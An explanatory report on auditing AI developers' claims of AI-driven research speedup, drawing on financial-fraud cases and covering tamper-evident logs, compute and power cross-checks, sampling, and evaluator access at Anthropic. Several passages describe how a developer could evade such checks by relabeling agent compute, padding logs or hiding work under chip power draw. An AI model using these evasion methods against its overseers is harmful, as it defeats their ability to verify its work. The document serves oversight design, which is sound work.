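Harry Markopolos's employer, a Boston investment firm, wanted to copy Bernard Madoff's steady returns. Without seeing Madoff's books, Markopolos concluded that Madoff's strategy could not produce them. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The scheme went undetected for nearly 20 years, according to *The Rat Without a Tail* (Forray, 2009).

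Madoff said he bought 30 to 35 large American stocks and protected them with options on the S&P 100 index. He said he sold call options, which give the buyer the right to buy at a set price, and bought put options, which give the right to sell. The options were supposed to cover the same dollar amount as the stocks. Anyone could look up how many such options existed.

Markopolos calculated in the SEC's *Exhibit 0137* (2001) that the 102,745 call contracts open on May 2, 2000 covered about $8 billion of stock, since each covered 100 times the index, which stood at 776.75. The open puts covered about $9.5 billion. Markopolos thought Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion or more. At $3 billion, Madoff would have held more than a third of the open calls, and at $7 billion nearly 90%. Markopolos argued that other traders would have noticed and exploited anyone that large. When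 he resubmitted his case to the SEC in March 2001, he added that journalists believed the fund held over $12 billion, one and a half times what the calls had covered.

Even the low estimate of the size of Madoff's operation was implausible, so the calculation did not require a good one. The minimum-inference test for AI agents likewise checks whether a claim is possible under generous assumptions.

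Madoff could have replied that he traded options privately with banks instead of on an exchange. According to Varma, Markopolos argued that trades that large would have exceeded the limits banks set on their dealings with any one party, and he asked the SEC to check with the banks' trading desks. Kearns (2008) adds that brokers usually offset private trades in the public market, so the trades should have shown up there anyway. At the end of November 2008, the open S&P 100 options could have supported only about $3.25 billion of Madoff's strategy.

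The mismatch could not show what Madoff was doing. Markopolos considered three possibilities: that Madoff was extraordinarily skilled or lucky, that the returns were real but came from something else (possibly trading ahead of customers of Madoff's brokerage), or that the fund was a Ponzi scheme. He wrote that he had no hard evidence of fraud and asked the SEC to visit.

Some investors checked Madoff's results by having statements sent to their own banks. But Madoff's brokerage produced both the trade records and the statements, so the two would always agree. One European fund asked to send in outside accountants, learned that only Madoff's brother could audit the results, and still invested over $200 million.

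The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* lists versions of Markopolos's complaint that the SEC received in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last described about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The SEC closed all its investigations of Madoff without action, according to Klock. The scheme ended in December 2008, when investors tried to withdraw more money than Madoff had. Markopolos later told Congress that comparing Madoff's supposed stock trades with the exchange's daily volumes would also have exposed him, as *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports.

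### Counting customers at Luckin Coffee

Outside data caught Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in the United States, much faster. In January 2020 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when a company's shares fall, published an anonymous report on Luckin. The report's investigators had sent about 1,500 people to Luckin's stores, recorded more than 11,000 hours of video and collected over 25,000 customer receipts. They counted 263 items sold per store per day, while Luckin's figures for late 2019 implied about 495.

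Counting orders by pickup number would have overstated how many orders Luckin's stores filled. An outsider could buy a coffee at opening time and another at closing time and subtract one number from the other, but the investigators found that the numbers skipped ahead during the day, which made stores look busier than they were. Luckin could not inflate the number of people the cameras recorded.

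Muddy Waters had a financial reason to make Luckin look bad, and Luckin denied the report. However, in April 2020, about two months after the report, Luckin said an internal investigation had found about 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $310 million) of fabricated sales over three quarters. The fraud came out because EY, which was auditing Luckin's annual accounts, reported suspicious transactions to the board's audit committee, and the board followed up.

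### What this means for testing a speedup claim

| Company | Evidence the company could shape | Outside data that could test it | What ended the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | Line costs, budgets and capital spending | Equipment makers' sales | Internal auditors with ledger access |
| HealthSouth | Estimated insurance discounts | Insurers' payments | A finance chief who cooperated with investigators |
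| Wirecard | Bank documents passed on by the company | The banks' direct answers | Two banks' replies to EY |
| Madoff | Trade records and client statements | Open options contracts | Investors' withdrawals |
| Luckin | Sales records and pickup numbers | Customers on video | The auditor and the board |

An AI developer that knows an auditor's formula could keep a ratio steady, as WorldCom did. Suppose a regulator watches the agents' share of research compute, and the true share rises from 5% to 30% in a year. The developer could label the extra 25 percentage points as reinforcement learning and report 5% every quarter. Outside estimates of its total compute would not expose this, because the reported total would be correct.

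The relabeled compute would still have to appear somewhere, as WorldCom's line costs did. If reinforcement learning had really been 5% of the developer's research compute, the developer would be reporting at least six times the true amount, and the auditor could ask which models had received the training. The developer would then need to invent training runs, staff who worked on them and results. Each false record makes a contradiction more likely and adds to the number of people who know about the fraud. But the auditor has to look for these contradictions, and at WorldCom, staff in three accounting groups knew about the entries for about a year before anyone took effective action.

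A predictable audit also gives a company time to prepare. Andersen asked WorldCom for roughly the same 20 to 30 schedules each quarter and told management which tests it planned. In August 2001, shortly after Andersen said it would review certain construction accounts, a WorldCom accountant moved $544 million of false assets out of them and split the total into ten items of exactly $54.4 million. An auditor of an AI developer can publish its formulas and still keep its sample secret, for example by choosing which days of chip records to inspect only after those days have passed.

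In each comparison, at least one set of data should go directly to the auditor from a source the developer does not control, and someone has to be responsible for responding to a mismatch. Markopolos had good outside data and a sound calculation, but he could not demand Madoff's records. The SEC could demand them but did not check them properly. An audit agreement with an AI developer could specify who is told about an unexplained mismatch, how many days the developer has to answer, and which records the auditor may open if the answer is inadequate.

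## Tamper-evident records of experiments and compute use

An auditor learns little from a developer's records if the developer can rewrite them first. When WorldCom's staff cut the 2001 budget retroactively, anyone who saw only the new version would have found nothing unusual. A tamper-evident log would have exposed the change, because anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of the log can detect later alterations or deletions. An AI developer could keep such a log of its research, with an entry for every job that runs on its chips.

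### What an entry would hold

An entry would need a job identifier, the start and end times, the chips used, who or what launched the job, the code version and the result. Developers probably already record most of this in two kinds of software. A cluster scheduler, such as Slurm, decides which jobs run on which chips. An experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, stores the settings and scores of each run so researchers can compare runs. The table shows what these tools typically keep, though the largest developers may have built their own tools.

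| Field | Cluster scheduler | Experiment tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Job identifier | Yes | Yes, but usually a different one |
| Start and end | Yes | Yes |
| Chips used | Yes | Often |
| Who or what launched it | Account name | Account name |
| Code version | Not by default | Usually |
| Result | Only whether the job finished or failed | Scores |

The field recording whether a person or an AI agent ran a job matters most for checking a claimed speedup, but it is also the weakest. If an agent works under a researcher's account, its jobs look the same as the researcher's. A developer could give each agent a separate account, linked to the person supervising it, and add a reference to the agent's transcript. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive records of their intermediate work, which can make that work easier to audit than a person's. The entry should also name whoever proposed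 the experiment, because an agent may only be launching a person's idea.

### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 32 bytes. In hexadecimal, its output for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its output for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Any change to the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A developer can therefore give an auditor a file's hash today and keep the file private. If the auditor opens the file a year later and its hash matches, nobody has changed the file.

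A hash chain is the simplest log built from hashes. The developer hashes the first entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and continues in the same way, so the latest hash depends on every earlier entry. If someone changes the number of chips in entry 500,000 from 64 to 640, every hash from that point on changes, and the latest one no longer matches the auditor's copy.

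Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow because the auditor has to recalculate every later hash. For an entry in the middle of a million, that takes half a million hashes, or 16 megabytes of data. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a Merkle tree instead. For a log of 80 million events, they compared a 3-kilobyte proof from their tree with 800 megabytes of data for a chain.

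A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the developer hashes each one, then hashes neighboring pairs together (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8). Two more rounds produce hashes for groups 1–4 and 5–8, then a single hash, called the root, that depends on all eight entries.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the developer supplies that entry and the hashes of entry 4, pair 1–2 and group 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and should arrive at the root. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof, which grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. A log with 2^20 (1,048,576) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A developer that logged about 2,900 jobs a day would fill such a log in a year.

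A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor received the root when the log had four entries, which was the hash of group 1–4. When the log has eight entries, the developer supplies the hash of group 5–8. If combining the two hashes gives the new root, the first four entries are still there and unchanged. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

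Websites already rely on such logs. A site proves its identity with a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, and an authority that issues a certificate to an impostor may put the site's visitors at risk without the owner knowing. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) described public Merkle tree logs of certificates, which site owners can search for certificates they never requested. A log returns a signed, dated receipt for each certificate and must add it to the tree within a fixed time. Google's Chrome browser has required proof of logging for new certificates since 2018. A 2021 revision, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, replaced the original protocol.

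Speed should not be an obstacle either. Crosby and Wallach's prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core. Anthropic's research and engineering agents averaged at least 370 decisions a second in August 2026, so one core from 2009 could have handled several times that load.

### False entries, missing entries and second logs

A tamper-evident log can't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. If a developer records 640 chips for a job that used 64, the proofs will show only that nobody has changed the figure since. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user could insert garbage, and aim only to prevent anyone from hiding or changing an entry afterward. False entries are also harder to spot in a research log than in a certificate log, because a bank can recognize a certificate it never requested, but no outsider knows which experiments a developer ran.

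The log still makes lying harder, because the developer must commit to each entry before it knows which ones the auditor will check, and perhaps before it knows what speedup it will want to report. The developer should log each job when it starts and add the result when it ends. If it then leaves out a crash or an embarrassing result, the log will show a start entry with no result, which the developer cannot remove undetected.

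Omissions are a separate problem, because an inclusion proof cannot reveal a job that nobody logged. To prevent omissions, Certificate Transparency relies on browsers to reject certificates that lack a receipt. A scheduler could likewise refuse to start a job without a receipt from the log, but the developer controls the scheduler. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers hardware-based systems that keep detailed logs of all operations for people to audit. Such hardware would make omissions harder if the auditor could trust it and knew about every chip.

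A developer could also keep two logs, for example one with few agent jobs to show a regulator and another with many to show investors. Each log would be consistent with its own earlier versions, so each reader's proofs would pass. Laurie and colleagues note that comparing roots exposes this, since different logs have different roots. Crosby and Wallach suggest that users pass the signed roots they receive to several auditors, who exchange them and demand consistency proofs.

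Independent organizations called witnesses can make this comparison routine. Each witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one it signed. If a log has three witnesses and a root needs two signatures to be valid, two conflicting logs could both have valid roots only if at least one witness signed both. A cloud company, an audit firm and a regulator could act as witnesses without seeing any experiments, because a root is only 32 bytes and does not reveal the entries.

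### Matching the log to chips and power

An auditor can look for false and missing entries by comparing the total chip-hours in the log with the number available. A developer with 10,000 research chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the log adds up to 5.4 million, the other 1.8 million went to idle time, repairs or unlogged jobs, and the developer has to show how much went to each. If the log adds up to 8 million, at least a tenth of the logged chip-hours are false.

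Cloud companies' records provide an outside total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's compute with this formula:

computation = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

The provider would add up the chip-hours used by all of a customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours it billed. A research audit could similarly compare the developer's log with the provider's bill. However, a customer with a long-term contract may pay for idle chips too, so the bill gives only an upper limit on use.

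Utilization is the hardest part of the formula to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload and hardware. A job that needs 1,000 chip-hours at 100% utilization takes 2,500 at 40% and 10,000 at 10%. A developer can therefore hide work by logging a slow job and using the spare capacity for something else. To counter this, the paper suggests assuming that declared jobs ran efficiently, so that the developer has to explain any excess chip-hours.

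A power meter on the chips would give the auditor a reading that does not pass through the developer's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss. A chip's energy use per operation depends on the clock speed, the number format and even the values it multiplies, all of which the operator controls. A few energy-intensive operations can therefore draw as much power as many low-energy ones.

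Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Real hardware might not reach this worst case, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy could still hide at least 41%. If the auditor can also re-run the declared work under the observed conditions and impose other restrictions, the limit falls to 5.9%.

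These limits concern unlogged work, which matters most when a developer understates its speedup. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work ran, and say that a power meter alone cannot confirm this.

Finer measurements can help identify the type of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a model. A program learned those patterns and flagged anything that didn't match them. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson also summarizes two earlier 2026 studies that taught programs to recognize training from labeled examples. The programs were 97% and 98% accurate on ordinary work, but one detected only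 43% of one kind of disguised training.

Kimpson's test used one chip, a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. If an operator secretly trains a model while the auditor records the reference patterns, the detector can miss later training. False alarms could also overwhelm an auditor. At one per 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, although that rate is estimated from a single alarm.

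The method would be less useful against a developer that relabels agent work as reinforcement learning, because both consist largely of inference. The code version in the log would be better evidence, since it shows whether a job updated a model's weights.

### Re-running a random sample

Re-running a logged job tests whether its code, data and settings produce the recorded result. An auditor needs only a sample. If a share *f* of the entries is false and the auditor re-runs *n* jobs chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one false entry is:

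chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of entries that are false | 30 jobs re-run | 100 jobs re-run | Jobs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 5% | 79% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 20% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |

When an auditor re-runs a random sample of jobs from a large log, the chance of finding a false entry hardly depends on the log's size. If 5% of entries are false, re-running 59 jobs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the log has 100,000 entries or 100 million. This assumes that re-running a false entry always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the auditor needs to re-run 119 jobs for the same chance.

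Jobs differ widely in size, so the auditor should give each chip-hour, rather than each job, an equal chance of selection. Suppose one false entry among a million accounts for 10% of recorded chip-hours. A random sample of 100 jobs would almost certainly miss it, while a random sample of 100 chip-hours would almost certainly include some of its hours. Financial auditors sample dollars in the same way, so a large invoice is more likely to be selected than a small one.

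The auditor should draw the sample only after the developer has given the witnesses the root for that period. Otherwise, the developer could replace any false entries in the sample with true ones. The auditor also has to allow for innocent differences, because chips can give slightly different results on the same program. Baker and colleagues think developers can control this randomness with little overhead for inference, and that in some training experiments it is small compared with the signs of cheating.

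Controlled inference would also let an auditor test claims about who did the work. If the log credits an agent with the code for an experiment, the auditor could rerun the same model on the recorded input, with the same random settings, and compare its output with the logged code. A mismatch would suggest that someone else wrote or edited the code. A match would be weaker evidence that the agent did the work if the input already contained most of the solution.

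Auditors may be able to account for all of the compute without re-running every job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running part of the declared work and classifying the rest by simpler signs, such as connections between chips that are too slow for a large training run. The cost of re-running jobs would limit how many an auditor could check this way.

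### Checks on training records

Frontier training runs are too large for an auditor to repeat, so researchers have looked for ways to check them in pieces. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save to their memory a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The developer would keep a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate copies of the weights. An inspector would pick chips at random, read the saved hashes and ask for the transcript that explains each one. The inspector would then repeat short segments of the training, starting from one saved copy of the weights and checking that the result is close to the next.

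Smaller training runs take more inspections to detect. Shavit considered a developer with 100,000 H100s, each saving a hash about every ten days, and calculated how many chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. A run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations would need 60, and one the size of GPT-3's, OpenAI's 2020 model, would need about 24,000. Many research experiments are smaller still, so this method suits final training runs much better than experiments.

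Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a test that needs less compute. A model briefly performs better on examples it has just trained on. Suppose its average error is 3.0 on text it has never seen and 2.8 on the batch the transcript lists as most recent. This gap of 0.2 supports the transcript if the gap was close to zero in the previous saved copy. If the gap did not grow, the developer may have skipped the batch or invented the saved copy. In experiments with small language models, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of forged transcripts using as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. They do not claim that the tests would stop every forgery, and the auditor must be able to see the training data.

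Reinforcement learning is harder to check. Shavit suggests having developers commit to their data and settings before training, so that they cannot invent a matching transcript afterward. But in some kinds of reinforcement learning the model generates its own data during training, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the idea to these cases.

A verified training record would help check a speedup claim mainly by providing an accurate compute figure. This would replace estimates as wide as Epoch's for GPT-5, removing a large source of error from the residual. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies for verifying AI work still need to be built or stress-tested. The schedulers, trackers and Merkle trees needed for an experiment log already exist, so a developer could start one much sooner than it could prove how it trained a frontier model.

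### What the log would reveal about a speedup

The start and end times of experiments would allow an auditor to estimate labor acceleration without a survey. Suppose a project alternates between two days of running an experiment and two days of staff work on the results and the next design. If AI makes the staff four times as fast, their part shrinks to half a day and the cycle from 4 days to 2.5. If logged cycles still take 3.6 days, the staff part takes 1.6 days, and the acceleration is only 1.25x. Researchers often run several projects at once, so the auditor should compare many projects of similar size.

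The number of experiments per researcher is easy to calculate from the log, but failures and repeats can inflate it. Suppose a team ran 1,000 jobs a month before it adopted agents. A fifth of them crashed, and a tenth of the rest repeated earlier work, leaving 720 new results. The team now runs 4,000 jobs a month, but half of them crash and 30% of the rest are repeats, leaving 1,400 new results. Jobs have quadrupled, while new results have risen about 1.9-fold. An experiment that runs properly and disproves an idea should count as a result, and some repeats are useful checks on earlier findings.

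The auditor can check claims about automation, such as Anthropic's figure of 26%, against the share of jobs that agents launch. This share should be calculated both by number of jobs and by chip-hours, because agents that launch 90% of the jobs but use 15% of the chip-hours are probably running many small tests while people decide on the expensive ones. The auditor can also use code versions to trace which experiments led to a method in the next frontier model. If agents launched most experiments but few of those that led to adopted methods, their contribution to progress may be much smaller than their share of jobs.

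All these comparisons need a baseline. Developers may still have scheduler records from 2024, and they could hash them now and give the root hash to witnesses. This would stop anyone from secretly changing the records later to fit a claimed speedup, though it would not prove that the records were accurate to begin with.

### How trivial runs could mislead

A developer could inflate its experiment count with very little extra compute. Suppose it runs 100,000 real jobs that use 50 chip-hours each on average, and agents launch 20% of the jobs and use 20% of the compute. It then has agents launch another 900,000 jobs, each of which uses one chip for 36 seconds. The extra jobs add less than 0.2% to the chip-hours, but they increase the number of jobs tenfold and raise the agents' share of jobs from 20% to 92%. The agents' share of chip-hours stays at about 20%. Re-running the jobs would not reveal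 the inflation, because every extra entry is accurate.

Measuring by chip-hours makes padding harder, because the developer has to either use real chips or claim compute it did not use. Baker and colleagues list several ways to falsely claim compute. An operator could log the same job several times, include code that never runs, or declare inference whose output it can predict without running the full model. They suggest searching for near-duplicate jobs, using software to look for unused code, and checking the model's internal calculations as well as its output. They expect unused code to be the hardest to catch.

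Agents can also inflate a log without anyone intending it, because Chan and colleagues expect automated researchers to produce far more experiments than people can easily review. A jump in the number of jobs is therefore weak evidence that a developer is lying, and auditors should ask what the new jobs were for. Baker and colleagues propose staff interviews as one way to verify developers' claims. An auditor could pick log entries at random and ask the researcher responsible for each one what the experiment tested and what the team did with the result.

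Conversely, a developer that wants to report a smaller speedup could pack hundreds of agent experiments into one job under a researcher's account. The scheduler would record one job, but the experiment tracker might record hundreds of runs. If the number of runs per job rises from 2 to 50 within a few months, the auditor should open some of those jobs and read the agents' transcripts.

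## Why compute, staffing and experiment data are hard to share with auditors

An agent's transcript can show an auditor who really did an experiment, but it also reveals what the developer is working on and what it has found. Most data an auditor could use to test a claimed speedup have the same problem. Developers have several reasons to withhold such data, and each reason applies to different kinds.

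### The obstacles and the data they affect

The most common reason is to protect trade secrets, a concern that is greatest for experiment records. A rival that read a developer's log could see which training methods failed and skip them. According to METR, Anthropic described its cuts to the evidence in METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also gave a safety reason, saying that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster.

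Security is a separate worry, because once an auditor holds a copy of a research plan, thieves could steal it from the auditor as well as from the developer. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about their costs and plans. The law does not stop a developer from showing its records to an auditor, but it matters if the auditor circulates figures for several developers. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had a rule of thumb for such surveys, written for health care but widely used elsewhere. An outside party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine at least five companies,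 none contributing more than a quarter. Epoch estimates that the five leading developers had a total of 6.15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with 28% at OpenAI and 26% at Google DeepMind, so even a combined compute figure for all five would have failed the rule.

Compute splits and speedup estimates can also move share prices. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026, so an auditor with unpublished figures would have had inside information. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy that warns staff about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

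Cloud contracts can limit the sharing of bills and capacity figures. They usually require both sides to keep prices confidential, so an auditor who wants a bill directly from the cloud company may need consent from both the company and its customer. Consent would be easier to get if the auditor asked for chip-hours without prices.

Employees' privacy makes it harder to share payroll data, interviews and records of how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting only the median and mean across all researchers. Team medians would protect privacy less, since the median for a team of three is one person's exact figure.

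Developers also worry about auditors who also evaluate their rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside one company could take secrets to another. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. An observer could make staff less candid in interviews, and the ban would shrink an already small pool of qualified reviewers.

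### How sensitive each figure is

Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of all 14 of their metrics. The table gives their ratings for the six most relevant to a claimed speedup.

| Metric | Sensitivity | What disclosure could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | High | Resources compared with rivals, research productivity |
| Headcount and staff performance | Moderate to high | Salaries, research strategy |
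| Capital share | Moderate | The basic structure of research spending |
| Compute efficiency | Low to moderate | Whether the developer is ahead or behind |
| Researchers' time | Low to moderate | Work patterns, and priorities if the categories are detailed |
| Staff-reported productivity | Low | Little that helps a rival |

The distribution of compute is one of the best signs of an understated speedup, but it is also the most sensitive of the 14 metrics. Staff-reported productivity is the least sensitive and one of the least reliable. Outsiders can already estimate staff numbers from LinkedIn, so headcount is rated highly sensitive mainly because Chan and colleagues would collect salaries and performance goals with it. Experiment logs are not among the metrics, but a full log would probably be more sensitive than any of them.

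One objection to this secrecy is that rivals already know most company-level figures. Some appear in investor memos, share-sale filings and developers' own posts, and researchers who change employers take their general knowledge with them. If a rival can already estimate a number to within 20% or 30%, the developer loses little by giving an auditor the exact one.

A developer has a better case for withholding its experiment records than for withholding a compute split with four or five broad categories. If a rival learned that agents use 30% of a successful developer's research compute, it might spend more on agents itself. But to copy the developer's results, it would also need to know what those agents do, which is in the logs and transcripts.

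### What METR has seen

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public record of what a developer will show an outsider. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the February report. In March, Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement with an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for faster progress, and the questions from its staff survey. METR's list of what it received includes no headcount, compute spending or experiment records. METR suggested tracking spending on the inputs to AI research.

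The survey questions were probably the least secret of these materials, but they exposed the biggest flaws. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a safety level. They were then asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 respondents could choose it whether the true chance was 1% or 49%. Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up could push answers toward lower risk, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

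Anthropic had the right to veto that review or remove sensitive information from it, but did neither. It had the same rights over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of a different section of its August report, and again removed nothing. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

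METR had much more access for its November assessment of research speedup. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for future models, according to a German translation of METR's text in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

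Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, and in this case it removed most of the key evidence. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what they covered. thezvi reports that the cuts included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

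These cuts make it harder for outsiders to judge the estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figure of 1.9x ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x under other reasonable analysis choices, and fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. A reader who could see the withheld evidence might know which figure deserves the most weight. In the translated text, METR admitted that the public must rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

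### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and giving them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express, relaying Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5, and that Anthropic had softened its position by October 8. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

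Anthropic announced terms with METR on October 15. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

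These terms could help with a speedup check, but only as far as the risk teams' own access goes. If those teams cannot open payroll records, cloud bills or the cluster scheduler's logs, METR's staff may not be able to either. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as commercial secrets. METR might therefore see a compute split that it could not publish.

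In the autumn, METR was still the only evaluator with employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had a narrower role and needed approval to publish, and Anthropic was still working out terms with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI had not presented a plan of its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. McCandlish said that the November speedup assessment was separate from the embedding program, and METR had not identified anything on its list of publications up to November 5 as the embedded team's work.

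METR takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them, and critics quoted by Tom's Hardware compare this to conflicts of interest in accounting.

### What each remedy reveals and leaves hidden

| Remedy | What the auditor learns | What the developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The contents of individual records | Systems the auditor does not know about |
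| Tiered access | More detail at each higher tier | Anything above the auditor's tier |
| Industry-wide totals | The average across developers | A false figure from one developer |
| Trusted intermediary | Whether a claim passed the test | Anything the intermediary missed |
| Secure hardware | The result of an agreed calculation | False input data |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether a ratio has the stated value | False input data |

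On-site inspection is the best of these options for catching a false report, because the auditor can trace a job from the log to its code and transcript. The records also stay in the building, which reduces the risk of theft, but the public sees only the auditor's conclusion.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into tiers by how much it trusts them. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Cross-checks depend on comparing several kinds of data, so investigations limited to narrow questions are poorly suited to them.

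Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published industry-wide totals. These totals would keep each company's figure private, but they would also make a false report hard to trace. For example, if agents used 30% of Anthropic's research compute and 20% at each of the other four leading developers, the industry share would be about 22%, assuming the developers' research compute is split in the same proportions as Epoch's figures for their total compute. If Anthropic reported 5% instead, the industry share would fall to 17%. A government with the separate figures could tell which developer had caused the change, but a reader of the published total could not.

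A trusted intermediary would collect the figures, run the cross-check and publish only the conclusion. METR's four-company exercise worked somewhat like this. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but did not control its conclusions.

The precautions that make an intermediary trustworthy can also make it less useful. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames and lets only the researchers on a project see its data. Clubic reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. An intermediary that kept every developer's data apart in this way could not compare developers, and in the accounting studies, comparison with other companies was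 the best indicator of fraud.

An auditor who receives only yes-or-no answers can still closely estimate a figure by asking repeatedly. For example, the auditor could ask whether the agents' share of compute is above 50%, then whether it is above 25% or 75%, depending on the first answer, and so on. Seven answers would narrow the share to within one percentage point, because they allow 2^7 = 128 combinations. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions before the auditor sees any data.

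Secure hardware would replace the intermediary with a protected part of a processor that runs only an agreed program. The developer would load its encrypted records, and the processor would release the ratio with a signature showing which program had produced it. In its recommendations on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls for a consortium of government and industry to prototype verification technology and build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data center.

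### Proving a ratio without its parts

Cryptography can prove a ratio without revealing the two numbers behind it. One method uses commitments, which the cryptographer Torben Pedersen described in 1991. To commit to its agent compute *A*, the developer picks a secret random number *r* and gives the auditor:

commitment to A = g^A × h^r

Here *g* and *h* are public values from a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent from a power. The auditor cannot learn *A* from the commitment, and the developer cannot later claim that it committed to a different number. The developer commits to its total research compute *T* in the same way, with another random number *s*.

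Suppose the developer says that agents use exactly 30% of its research compute, so 100 × A − 30 × T = 0. The auditor raises the commitment to A to the power of 100 and divides it by the commitment to T raised to the power of 30. If the claim is true, the *g* terms cancel and leave h^(100r − 30s). The developer then reveals the number 100r − 30s, and the auditor checks that *h* raised to that power gives the same result. The auditor learns that the share is 30% but not whether the developer has 10,000 chips or a million. For claims such as "at least 30%", the developer would add a range proof, which shows that a hidden number is not negative.

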